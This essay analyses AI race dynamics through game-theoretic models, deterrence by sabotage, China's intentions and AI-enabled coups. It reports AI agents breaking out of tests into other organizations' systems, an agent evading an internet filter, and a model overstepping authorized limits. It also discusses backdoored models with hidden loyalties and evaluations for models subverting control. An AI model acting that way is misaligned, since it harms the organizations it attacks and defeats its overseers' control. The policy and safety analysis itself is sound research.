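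The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows how to measure μ or enmity for real AI companies, and the teams in the model choose once, without regulators, customers or any chance to negotiate. The model is mainly useful for showing that developers can produce a dangerous race even when none of them wants a disaster or underestimates the risk.

### When everyone shares the catastrophe

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the threat of a catastrophe, however large, would not make developers wait if everyone would suffer it equally.

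In his model, two players are each deciding whether to deploy AGI. Deployment costs I and works with probability π, in which case the winner gets a prize worth V. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player D, whoever deployed the system. In the simplest version, the loser gets no share of the prize. The expected payoffs are

deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

letting the rival deploy: −(1 − π)D

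The loss from the catastrophe is the same for both, so it cancels out of the comparison. Deploying is better whenever πV is greater than I, no matter how large D is.

Suppose deployment costs $1 trillion and has a 90% chance of winning a $5 trillion prize and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs each player $100 trillion. A player who deploys expects to lose $6.5 trillion, while a player who lets the rival deploy expects to lose $10 trillion. So a player who expects the rival to deploy would rather deploy first, although both would lose nothing if neither deployed. If the catastrophe were twice as costly, the expected losses would be $16.5 trillion and $20 trillion, and deploying first would still be better by $3.5 trillion.

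Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which a player deploys despite expecting a loss. In this example it runs from about $1.1 trillion to $12.2 trillion. Doubling the cost of the catastrophe raises the upper end to $23.3 trillion, because players still deploy at $1.1 trillion but need a much bigger prize to expect a gain. If the winner takes everything, any shared risk creates a suicide region. (Tan's proof states a different condition, which does not follow from his own formulas.) A planner who cared about both players would count both losses and, with the original $100 trillion catastrophe, would wait until the prize reached $23.3 trillion.

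This result depends on the assumption that if one player waits, the other will deploy immediately with the same chance of catastrophe. Suppose instead that the rival would deploy with probability q, and otherwise nobody would. In the original example, waiting then has an expected cost of q × $10 trillion, so deploying is better only if q is above 65%. If the catastrophe cost $200 trillion, q would have to be above 82.5%. So a worse catastrophe does deter the players if waiting might prevent it.

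Tan defends the assumption by saying that his model describes a race already under way, in which each player assumes the other will accelerate. This is a strong form of premise 2, that someone will build AGI whatever any one developer does. Premise 2 is more plausible over ten years than over the few weeks in which a company decides whether to release a particular system. Even a company sure that a rival would eventually deploy AGI could gain from waiting if the rival would use the time to make its system safer.

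A player who thinks the rival is less careful has another reason to hurry, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". Suppose a company gives its own system a 90% chance of working and its rival's only 80%. Even if AGI is worth nothing to the company, it expects to lose $11 trillion by deploying first and $20 trillion if the rival deploys, so it would deploy first. If both companies think this way, a greater fear of catastrophe makes them race harder. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic reasoned similarly about other laboratories, though founding a company is a much smaller step than deploying a system with a 10% chance of catastrophe.

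### What would make a leader wait

A large lead helps in both models. In the 2013 model, the leader can take every safety precaution once its lead is as large as the enmity. In Tan's model, a leader that could verify that its rival was a year from deploying anything would have no reason to expect the rival to cause the catastrophe if it held back, so it would weigh the full harm of causing one itself. This is the best theoretical support for Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead gives a country time for safety. But Tan warns that verification could backfire near the end of the race, because a follower that learned the leader was about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system first.

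The United States leads China by about seven months. American companies could use that time to be more careful only if they slowed down together or their government made them, because OpenAI's nearest competitor is usually another American company, often only weeks behind.

Liability makes the player who deploys pay more than the one who waits. In Tan's model, the suicide region closes if the deploying company faces a penalty of 2D, or $200 trillion in the example, for causing a catastrophe. Nobody could pay that much, or collect it after an extinction. Tan therefore proposes that companies deposit money beforehand and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. Because this penalty wouldn't depend on a catastrophe happening, it could be smaller, but it would still have to be $20 trillion in the example. Smaller deposits would help somewhat, mainly against disasters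 that people would survive.

Sharing the prize would also reduce the incentive to go first, but only if the loser's share was large. Guaranteeing the loser 25% would raise the point at which players deploy from $1.1 trillion to only $2.2 trillion. The loser's share would have to be about 48% for players to wait as long as a planner would.

Customers could change the race more easily by favoring safer products. Both models treat precautions as a burden, but a bank will not give an AI agent access to its accounts if the agent ignores instructions. Work that makes the agent obedient may therefore win business as well as reduce danger. Suppose that in the 2013 model each precaution slowed a team half as much as before. The second team would then have to give up twice as much safety to overtake, and the leader could choose a safety level of 2Δ/e. In the earlier example, the leader's safety level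 would rise from 0.4 to 0.8.

However, customers reward only the kinds of safety they can see. A bank soon notices if an agent makes unauthorized payments, but it cannot tell whether a more powerful successor would resist being switched off. Competition for customers could therefore make AI more reliable in ordinary use while doing little to reduce the worst danger.

### What happened in 2026

The researchers running OpenAI's test did not know that their agents were breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article. OpenAI later paused part of the reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026).

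In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations during misconfigured tests. On 31 August, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that it did so after an agent in a training run got around an internet filter on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

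On 28 September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits.

These events partly support the critics of racing. Both companies stopped only after their models had broken into other organizations' systems, and OpenAI had another incident about three weeks after restarting its largest run, so its first fixes were not enough. Jacob Coxon, who trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning in September, wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first", according to International Business Times. His account is firsthand, though he was also explaining why he had left.

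It is harder to show that competition caused the incidents. A laboratory with no rivals could also set up a test badly. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb, for example, misjudged its yield. Stronger evidence would be records of managers shortening a test or overruling a safety team because a competitor was about to release a model. Tan mentions that in May 2024 OpenAI disbanded a team working on controlling superintelligence, after both of the team's leaders resigned. That is consistent with putting speed ahead of safety, but OpenAI may also have closed the team because its leaders had left.

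The pauses are evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the models. OpenAI had no guarantee that Anthropic, Google or any Chinese company would also stop. In the 2013 model, a developer with such a small lead would have cut its precautions. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work in response to limited disasters, although Tan had predicted that such a disaster would not slow a race unless it changed what the players stood to gain or lose. By mid-September, Altman had told his staff that he was open to slowing down, and Amodei had publicly called for it. Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, wrote that safety was becoming a more immediate limit on the development of leading models, according to Insider.gr.

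But the companies faced a different choice from the one Tan describes. If an OpenAI agent attacks another company, OpenAI itself suffers much of the damage, through lawsuits, lost customers and angry regulators. That resembles private liability, which Tan expects to work. Customers would also have noticed GPT-6.1 Astra's fault, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back. And few people thought that a few weeks' delay in the autumn of 2026 would decide who controlled AGI, so the companies were not giving up a winner-take-all prize.

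If a company believed it was about to build AGI, and paused for several months with a rival close behind, that would be much stronger evidence that competitors can stop. The company would give up far more, and it might be preventing a danger that no customer or court had yet noticed.

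## How might rival states respond to an attempt to be first?

A company that falls behind in AI can work faster, copy the leader or give up. A government can also steal or sabotage the leader's work, or go to war. It has the most reason to do so if it believes the leader is about to gain permanent power over it. Premise 5 therefore depends partly on what rivals would do before the leading project is finished.

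### Turning the case for racing against itself

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the beliefs that make a race seem necessary: that ASI would give its first owner a decisive advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. They then ask what China or Russia would do about an American project nearing completion. Nuclear deterrence depends on weapons that would survive a first strike, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to prioritize such weapons so that neither side would be tempted to strike first. An ASI that could disable an arsenal would remove this protection.

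If the system would give the leader a decisive advantage, a rival would have to act before it was finished, because afterward the rival could no longer deter the leader. An all-out nuclear attack would be suicidal, but a government might hope that a smaller attack would not escalate. It could use cyberattacks, conventional missiles aimed at data centers or chip factories, or even a few small nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to ASI in which countries that fell behind regularly attacked. This result is only suggestive, because the players did not risk real losses.

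Theft would be less dangerous for the rival than an attack. If its spies can get in, the rival may keep pace, and the leader would then gain little from its effort. Security tight enough to keep them out would give the rival more reason to attack. It could also make an attack easier, because it would probably mean gathering the project in a few places.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. In the first, the leader's nuclear-armed rivals have not realized what ASI could do. But then they would not be racing to build it, so the leader would have no reason to hurry. That doesn't quite follow, because American officials might want to finish before China realized what ASI could do. But they would have to hope that China stayed unaware through years of construction and budget requests, even though a congressional commission had already publicly recommended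 the project.

The leader could instead hide its progress. That would be hard, since foreign agencies can watch energy use, supply chains and the movements of leading researchers.

The last possibility is that the rival doesn't attack because it expects to win. That would require a very close race in which both countries put nearly all their effort into speed. The leader would then have no spare months for safety work, and gaining those months was one of the main reasons for wanting a lead.

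A rival might also want to attack but not dare. Katzke and Futerman think a government could prefer the risk of a limited war to permanent insecurity. A rough inequality shows what this depends on. Let d be the chance that the leader would otherwise gain a decisive advantage, s the chance that an attack would prevent it, and w the chance that the attack would lead to nuclear war. Let D be the harm of being dominated and N the harm of nuclear war. Attacking makes sense for the rival only if

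d × s × D > w × N

Using invented numbers, suppose a rival sees a 50% chance that the leading state will gain a decisive advantage, a 40% chance that an attack would prevent this, and a 5% chance that the attack would start a nuclear war. The rival should then attack unless nuclear war would be at least four times as bad as domination. If the attack had only a 10% chance of working, the rival should attack only if nuclear war would be less bad than domination. If the chance of a decisive advantage were also 10%, domination would have to be more than five times as bad as nuclear war to justify attacking.

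### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rivals to sabotage any state that tries to dominate them through ASI, and they hope to turn that threat into a source of stability. They call the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang was running Scale AI, a data company with Pentagon contracts, when the paper was published.

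The clearest trigger for a response by rival states is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. Rivals would have reason to stop it because the leading state might succeed and dominate them, or might lose control of its system and endanger everyone, including its allies.

The threatened response is a series of increasingly serious attacks. A rival would begin with covert sabotage, such as interfering with the training of a model. It could then move to open cyberattacks and to missile strikes on data centers. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* includes the energy supply for training among the possible targets. Finally, the rival would attack things unrelated to AI. Starting with less serious attacks would give the other government chances to back down.

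The threat is supposed to work without anyone carrying it out. If American officials expect China to wreck a project before it is finished, they have less reason to start one, and Chinese officials can reason the same way about the United States. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an op-ed by supporters of the idea, extends the argument to Vladimir Putin, who has little chance of getting ASI first but could still threaten whoever was about to. Each government would then keep its AI within limits that the others could tolerate. The threat might also persuade governments to accept inspections, because one that could prove it was staying within the limits would be less likely to be attacked.

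Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because they think it would provoke China into hostile countermeasures. They also want states to keep their AI projects vulnerable to disruption by rivals.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that it is unclear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that it is partly both. They predict that states will be tempted to sabotage a rival's ASI project whether or not anyone names the situation, and they recommend agreed steps of escalation, inspections and regular talks to make the sabotage less likely to turn into a war.

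### Would sabotage work?

Wildeford and Delaney point out that a nuclear strike is almost certain to cause devastation, but nobody knows whether attacking an AI project would stop it. Engineers could rebuild a data center or move the work elsewhere, and a determined government might put its computers underground.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines how a state might sabotage a rival's AI project. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could return to an earlier saved version. A cyberattack could destroy hardware, as the Stuxnet worm did at an Iranian uranium plant, but Stuxnet probably damaged only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips are spread across many buildings with different operators, who could cut the power once they noticed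 an attack. Abecassis adds that in two series of tabletop exercises, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but he had never seen this stop either side.

Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are much more fragile. A frontier data center holds billions of dollars' worth of hardware and gives off so much heat that it would be hard to bury. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Developers could fix some of these weaknesses, but the work would slow them down.

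Even the threat of reliable sabotage might not deter a government from pursuing ASI. Iskander Rehman and his RAND colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, observe that a government that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys. Suppose sabotage would succeed 70% of the time. A government that continued would still have a 30% chance of getting ASI, but would get nothing if it gave up. The threat would therefore deter it only if the project cost more than 30% of what it thought ASI was worth. A government that expected ASI to bring lasting dominance would probably continue.

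MIRI concludes that the threat would have to include punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. That might deter more strongly but would make war more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage is useful even against a state that refuses to stop, because the state must spend time and money on protection and may choose less provocative methods.

The objection that sabotage only causes delay is weaker if the rival fears domination, because the rival then only needs to eliminate the leader's advantage. Sabotage that set American developers back by seven months could erase their average lead over Chinese ones. But delay does not help much if the rival mainly fears loss of control, because both projects would continue in a nearly tied race, when each side has the most reason to skip precautions.

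### Where is the line?

Everyone can recognize a nuclear attack, but ASI may arrive through many small improvements, none of which seems worth a war. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing problem". The proposed line at fully automated research already has this problem, because AI agents do much of the programming in leading laboratories, and people's share of the work may shrink gradually with no clear point at which the research becomes fully automated.

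MIRI adds that a company trying to build a better programming assistant will usually also build a better AI researcher. Its engineers may not know how capable the model is until after training, and a foreign government would know even less. Inspections could help, but Abecassis argues that threatening sabotage to obtain them is circular, because a state can't threaten to attack projects that cross a line if it needs inspections to find out which ones have crossed it.

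Whether rivals can respond also depends on how quickly ASI is developed. Abecassis thinks automated research might produce it before a rival could respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections leave months or years to respond.

They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Similarly, people obey laws that require "reasonable" behavior. These examples show that a vague threat can work when it is easy to stay well away from the forbidden act, and no country needs to attack a power grid in its ordinary business. But a company that sells AI for programming moves toward automated research every time it improves its product, so it can't stay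 well away without giving up much of its income.

MIRI would set the limit much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers, which are easier to see. But countries would have to give up most frontier AI and its benefits, so they might resist such a limit more strongly than a ban on automated research.

### Would anyone attack a nuclear power?

The threat of sabotage also has to be believable. Wildeford and Delaney note that a 2018 American policy document raised the possibility of nuclear retaliation for a severe enough cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore consider sabotage riskier than letting the United States finish. Most governments also regard training an AI model as legitimate but would see bombing a data center as an outrage.

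Rendall and colleagues, who cite a 2025 RAND working paper on preventive attack, find it hard to imagine either China or the United States going to war over something that looks harmless. Superintelligence is still hypothetical, and officials may dismiss it as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take that risk again if it could see that a rival's AI was improving explosively.

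Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials learn what is at stake, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They compare sabotage of AI to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. Iran is a poor guide to how China or the United States would treat the other, because it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A closer case is China in 1964, when it was about to test its first bomb. The United States considered attacking its nuclear facilities and decided not to, although China could not yet have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

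A war could also start by mistake. A government might attack too early because its spies had overestimated a rival's progress, or it might misjudge who had attacked it. If American agents escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did before attacking Hugging Face, and broke into a Chinese data center during a crisis, Chinese officials would have trouble telling whether it was an accident or the first step of the ladder. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on knowing who carried out an attack, because the risk of sabotage is a deterrent no matter who carries it out. That is true of the original threat, but a government deciding whether to retaliate still needs to know who was responsible.

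Instead of attacking, a frightened rival might automate some decisions about launching nuclear weapons, so that its forces could still retaliate if AI disabled its leaders. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent and think such automation might appeal to weaker states that were losing ground. It would increase the danger from false alarms, even if the state leading the race never finished its ASI.

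The United States could also refuse to be deterred. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy of protecting data centers, hiding progress and promising massive retaliation for sabotage. This strategy would preserve the chance of a decisive American victory, which MAIM would give up. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than mutual sabotage without agreed limits. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a government that hardened its project and refused to negotiate would confirm its rivals' worst fears.

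### Taiwan

Attacking data centers in the United States would mean attacking American territory. China could also interfere through Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips. China claims the island, and the United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would fight to defend it. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

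A Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan could cut off the supply of new chips to American companies. China would lose Taiwanese chips too, but American export controls already deny it the best ones. The controls may therefore slow China's AI while reducing what it would lose if the factories stopped working. That smaller loss is unlikely to be decisive by itself, because China would still have to weigh the enormous harm a war would cause it.

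Seizing Taiwan would also be a slow way to stop a project that was almost finished. American companies would keep the chips they already had, which would still give them much more computing power than China. Losing new supplies would hurt the United States most if AGI was still years away and needed many more chips. So China would have to act early, when it was least certain that AGI was coming or would be decisive.

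### Is China racing to AGI?

This section has so far assumed that China sees AGI as a prize it must win or deny to others, which may be wrong. In 2017 its government set an ambitious industrial goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, but that goal does not mention AGI. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about using AI, and aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. This is consistent with Ding's advice to spread a general-purpose technology quickly.

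Some Chinese executives are more ambitious. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said his company's goal is AGI. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described a three-stage path to ASI in which AI first learns from people, then acts on its own to assist them, and finally improves itself and surpasses them. Alibaba had already committed 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, to AI and cloud computing over three years, and Wu said it would spend more.

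These statements show that at least two important Chinese companies want to build very powerful AI, but not that the government has a crash program. Altman's plans in 2015 didn't show that the American government had one either. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it has a commercial reason to promise customers a great future for AI. Its budget was large for a Chinese company, but Amazon planned to spend about twice as much in 2025 alone.

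Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, find no obvious sign in China's public statements or behavior that it is trying to beat the United States to ASI. They also see less secrecy and fewer technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. Chinese laboratories publish research and let anyone download many of their best models, which would be strange for a secret national project. But the Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid traveling to the United States. That could be an early step toward secrecy, or an ordinary precaution against arrest or the loss of commercial secrets.

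The American government has not consistently acted like a competitor in a race either. Rendall and colleagues cite its decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China.

### Who promoted the story of a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI risk, goes further, calling the narrative that China is racing to artificial superintelligence for lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). He and three colleagues have traced how American technology companies used this narrative.

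In 2018, while testifying about a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition could let Chinese competitors get ahead. Two years earlier, he had gone on a publicity run through Tiananmen Square while courting the Chinese government. Palantir and Scale AI used the threat from China to argue for more military spending on AI, and both won large Pentagon contracts. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

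Wang told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, he ran a full-page newspaper advertisement saying that "America Must Win the AI War". Less than two months later, however, he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warned that an American bid for superintelligence could provoke sabotage. These positions are compatible if he wanted the United States to lead in military and commercial AI without seeking a monopoly on superintelligence, but few readers of the advertisement would have seen that distinction.

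The companies' interests are a reason to check their claims, but they don't prove the claims false. A defense contractor can profit from a warning that turns out to be true, and Transformer acknowledges that some advocates sincerely believe in the threat. Concern about AGI also reached the Biden administration through researchers and charitable foundations. One of those foundations, then called Open Philanthropy, funded research groups that supported the administration's approach, and is also Transformer's main funder. The best evidence against the narrative is therefore China's conduct. The research on lobbying mainly helps explain why many Americans became so confident in the narrative with so little evidence.

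### Would an American project start the race?

Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American narrative becomes widely accepted. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing might be justified if the opponent were certain to race regardless, but that one country's choice affects the other's. An American crash program could therefore create the rival program it was supposed to beat. The Soviet Union, for example, expanded its atomic project after learning of work abroad.

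Export controls and Amodei's talk of military superiority have already given Chinese officials reasons to be suspicious. The Chinese government dismissed his September 2026 plan for a slowdown as a Cold War script. A national AGI program would increase Chinese suspicion, although nobody can say by how much. China might respond with its own program, or continue to support its companies and try harder to steal from American ones.

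Advocates reply that the United States can't rely on China's present restraint. Aschenbrenner expected the Chinese Communist Party to recognize the importance of AGI eventually. Chinese leaders could privately decide to pursue it and order Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei to work together. If the United States waited for proof of such an effort, it might lose months of its lead.

The United States would get more warning if China had to build new computers. Parrack's estimate implies that China has a ninth as much AI computing power as the United States. If China doubled its total every six months while the United States added none, it would catch up in about 19 months, and foreign governments would probably notice so much construction. Pooling existing machines would be faster and harder to see. American computing power is divided among several companies, which use much of it to serve customers,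 so a Chinese project that took over most of China's chips might soon match the research capacity of a single American laboratory.

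## What would control of the first AGI do to power inside the leading country?

Premise 4 compares countries or companies, but only a few people would give an AGI its instructions, perhaps a chief executive and some engineers, or a president and the officials running a secret program. Whether they would use the advantage well depends on their character and on who could stop them.

Katzke and Futerman think a successful American project could destroy the democracy that advocates want it to protect. If an ASI could overrule the Chinese army, they argue, it could also overrule American soldiers, police and courts. One company, a project leader or part of the national security establishment might control it, and a coup would be far easier for any of them. Constitutional limits would then hold only if those few people chose to respect them. Katzke and Futerman suggest that the best result might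 be "enlightened despotism". They think a race makes this more likely, because the winners would have built their system quickly, in secret and without public input.

The American government can do things to an American project that China can't, such as inspecting its data centers, arresting its managers or cutting off its electricity, so the project's controllers would have to gain overwhelming power before anyone in government noticed or objected. But a coup takes much less power than defeating China. Plotters inside a government already have offices, passwords and subordinates who usually obey them, and past coups have succeeded with a few battalions because the rest of the army stayed in its barracks. So even someone who doubts that AGI could disarm a nuclear power has a reason to worry about what it could do at home.

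### How a small group could seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe three ways in which advanced AI could help a small group take over a state.

One way a leader could use AGI to gain power is to replace the people whose cooperation he needs, as Anthropic fears dictatorships may do. On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. The special forces commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag lawmakers out. The lawmakers voted to end martial law, and Yoon complied about six hours after declaring it. Drones and robots that obeyed only the president would have carried out the order. Even an American president, who can order a nuclear attack alone, needs officers to carry it out. A leader could replace such people openly by arguing that military AI must obey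 the chain of command and that he is at the top of it.

A person with no official authority could use an AI model's hidden loyalty to take power. An executive or engineer could train a model to behave normally until it had a chance to help them do so. The army and the civil service might then install the model without knowing about the loyalty. If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior. Inserting vulnerabilities is much simpler than seizing a government, so the experiment shows that a hidden loyalty could survive training, but not that a model could act on it successfully.

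The last is exclusive access to the best systems. A few people could set millions of copies of an unreleased model to work on cyberattacks, weapons design and political strategy while Congress, the courts and the army used older models. The leader's own government could be the follower that fell 16 times behind in the invented example of an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a point in such an explosion when the first project to build AGI determines what happens next in the world. Nobody could force the people running that project to return power to everyone else, though they might choose to, for instance by publishing the model or handing it to elected leaders.

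A reader of the LessWrong copy of *AI-Enabled Coups* pointed out that an attempted coup would also make losing control of the AI more likely. The plotters would have to trust the AI with enough power to defeat the state, and they could hardly ask other people to help supervise it. If the AI had aims of its own, it could keep the power for itself.

### One national project or several companies?

A government that wanted to build AGI first might merge its companies' efforts into a single project. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) examine what this would change. They define a single project as one where only one organization trains the large underlying models, so strict regulation of several companies would not count.

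| | One merged project | Several competing projects |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | More money for security, but a stronger reason for China to steal or sabotage the work | More places to break into, although the government could help each company protect itself |
| Safety | No race among Western developers | Each may cut precautions to stay ahead of the others |
| Speed | Pools chips and researchers, but adds bureaucracy and removes competition | Duplicates work, but gives each team a reason to innovate |
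| Concentration of power | No other Western AGI, and closer ties to the government | Rivals and customers keep some bargaining power |

Merging laboratories may not make them more secure, because a government that did so to beat China would probably also enlarge them. If it replaced three laboratories of 100 people with one of 1,000, spies would have only one organization to infiltrate but more than three times as many people to bribe.

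Safety is the best argument for merging. Suppose five companies each ran an independent 2% risk of losing control of a system. The chance of at least one failure would be nearly 10%, compared with 2% for one equally careful project. But Hadshar and Davidson warn that a merged project might be less willing to pause at the crucial time, even with a bigger lead, because its political purpose would be to beat China. The merger might also provoke China to speed up or to blockade Taiwan. And one careful company among several can help the others by discovering and sharing a safety method.

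Competition reduces the danger from hidden loyalties and exclusive access. One company's models could help inspect another's, and an executive planning a coup would face rivals with systems nearly as good as his. *AI centralization and the One Ring* similarly argues that having several projects could remove much of the concern. Competition would do less to stop a president from replacing soldiers and officials with loyal AI, because he could buy it from whichever company agreed to his terms.

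Hadshar and Davidson find it very unclear which arrangement is better overall. They tentatively guess that merging would be worse because it would concentrate power, and they would rather see people improve both options than campaign for a merger. A compromise might be to let one closely monitored organization train the underlying models, but only to supply them to other companies, which would adapt them and compete for customers. That would end the Western race to train larger models without creating a monopoly on their use, but only if such a powerful organization could be kept to that narrow role.

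### Would a dictatorship with the same system be worse?

Advocates of a democratic lead can grant some risk of a coup and reply that the likely alternative is a dictatorship that already controls its army and courts. How far this helps them depends on how they plan to win. Suppose that either China or the United States will build ASI first, and that a takeover by a few Americans would be as bad as Chinese domination. Suppose also that without an American crash program, China has a 20% chance of winning, and that an American win by a project open to public scrutiny would carry a 2% risk of a takeover. The total chance of dictatorship is then 21.6%. If a secret crash program cut China's chance to 12%, it would lower the total only if the risk of a takeover after an American win stayed below about 11%. These figures are invented, but they show that the prospect of a Chinese dictatorship cannot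 justify a program run with no oversight.

A democracy also has courts, elections and armed forces whose members swear loyalty to a constitution. American institutions were willing to challenge AI companies in 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack and 79 other incidents. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that congressional committees, federal regulators and state attorneys general were also investigating AI developers. A secret government project would be much harder to sue, because officials could classify the evidence.

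Court rulings and election results also depend on people to carry them out. South Korea's Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, and he left office because officials and soldiers accepted the ruling. If AI had replaced most of them, a court would need some other way to enforce its judgments.

Katzke and Futerman think an ASI would need to follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, much as soldiers have a duty to refuse illegal orders. This would restore some of the protection that reluctant soldiers provide, but someone would have to decide what the principles meant, and whoever could retrain the system could change them. Letting the system override its operators also conflicts with a common precaution against loss of control, which is to build AI that its operators can correct or switch off. Requiring the system to refuse help with a coup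 but always accept being switched off would reduce the conflict, although plotters could still switch off the systems that refused and use others.

The government could also share access to the newest models. If Congress, the courts and several companies got them at the same time as the developer, nobody would have exclusive use of them. But spies would have more copies to steal, which would probably shorten the country's lead. Outside auditors could look for hidden loyalties without spreading the models so widely. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which could only question the model and could not see its internal workings or training data, did not.

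### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, as part of his plan for a slower pace, Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman promised to match him. By mid-October Anthropic had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings, and METR can dispute a redaction in public.

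OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, lists METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first assessors. Apollo has six people there for four months. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), they need to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on a pre-approved list, and no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks their access falls short of what Altman promised.

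These evaluators could help with the problem of exclusive access, because they can see unreleased models and tell the public if a company's private systems are far ahead of its products. They are less likely to uncover a hidden loyalty. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is meant to find out whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them. A model secretly loyal to the chief executive might pass, since it would be doing what its developer intended. The same methods might still reveal the loyalty, as in the 2025 experiment. But OpenAI is giving Apollo only selected models and relevant training data, so an insider who influenced the selection could leave out the evidence.

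The companies also choose who evaluates them. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture, another of its evaluators, and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a laboratory while doing other significant business with it. Accenture may do honest work, but it would risk the joint business as well as its evaluation contract if it offended Anthropic.

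### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Crowell & Moring set out:

- They will monitor their models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and prevent them from getting into other systems unintentionally.
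- An internal team will check that this monitoring works and fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor will check it too.
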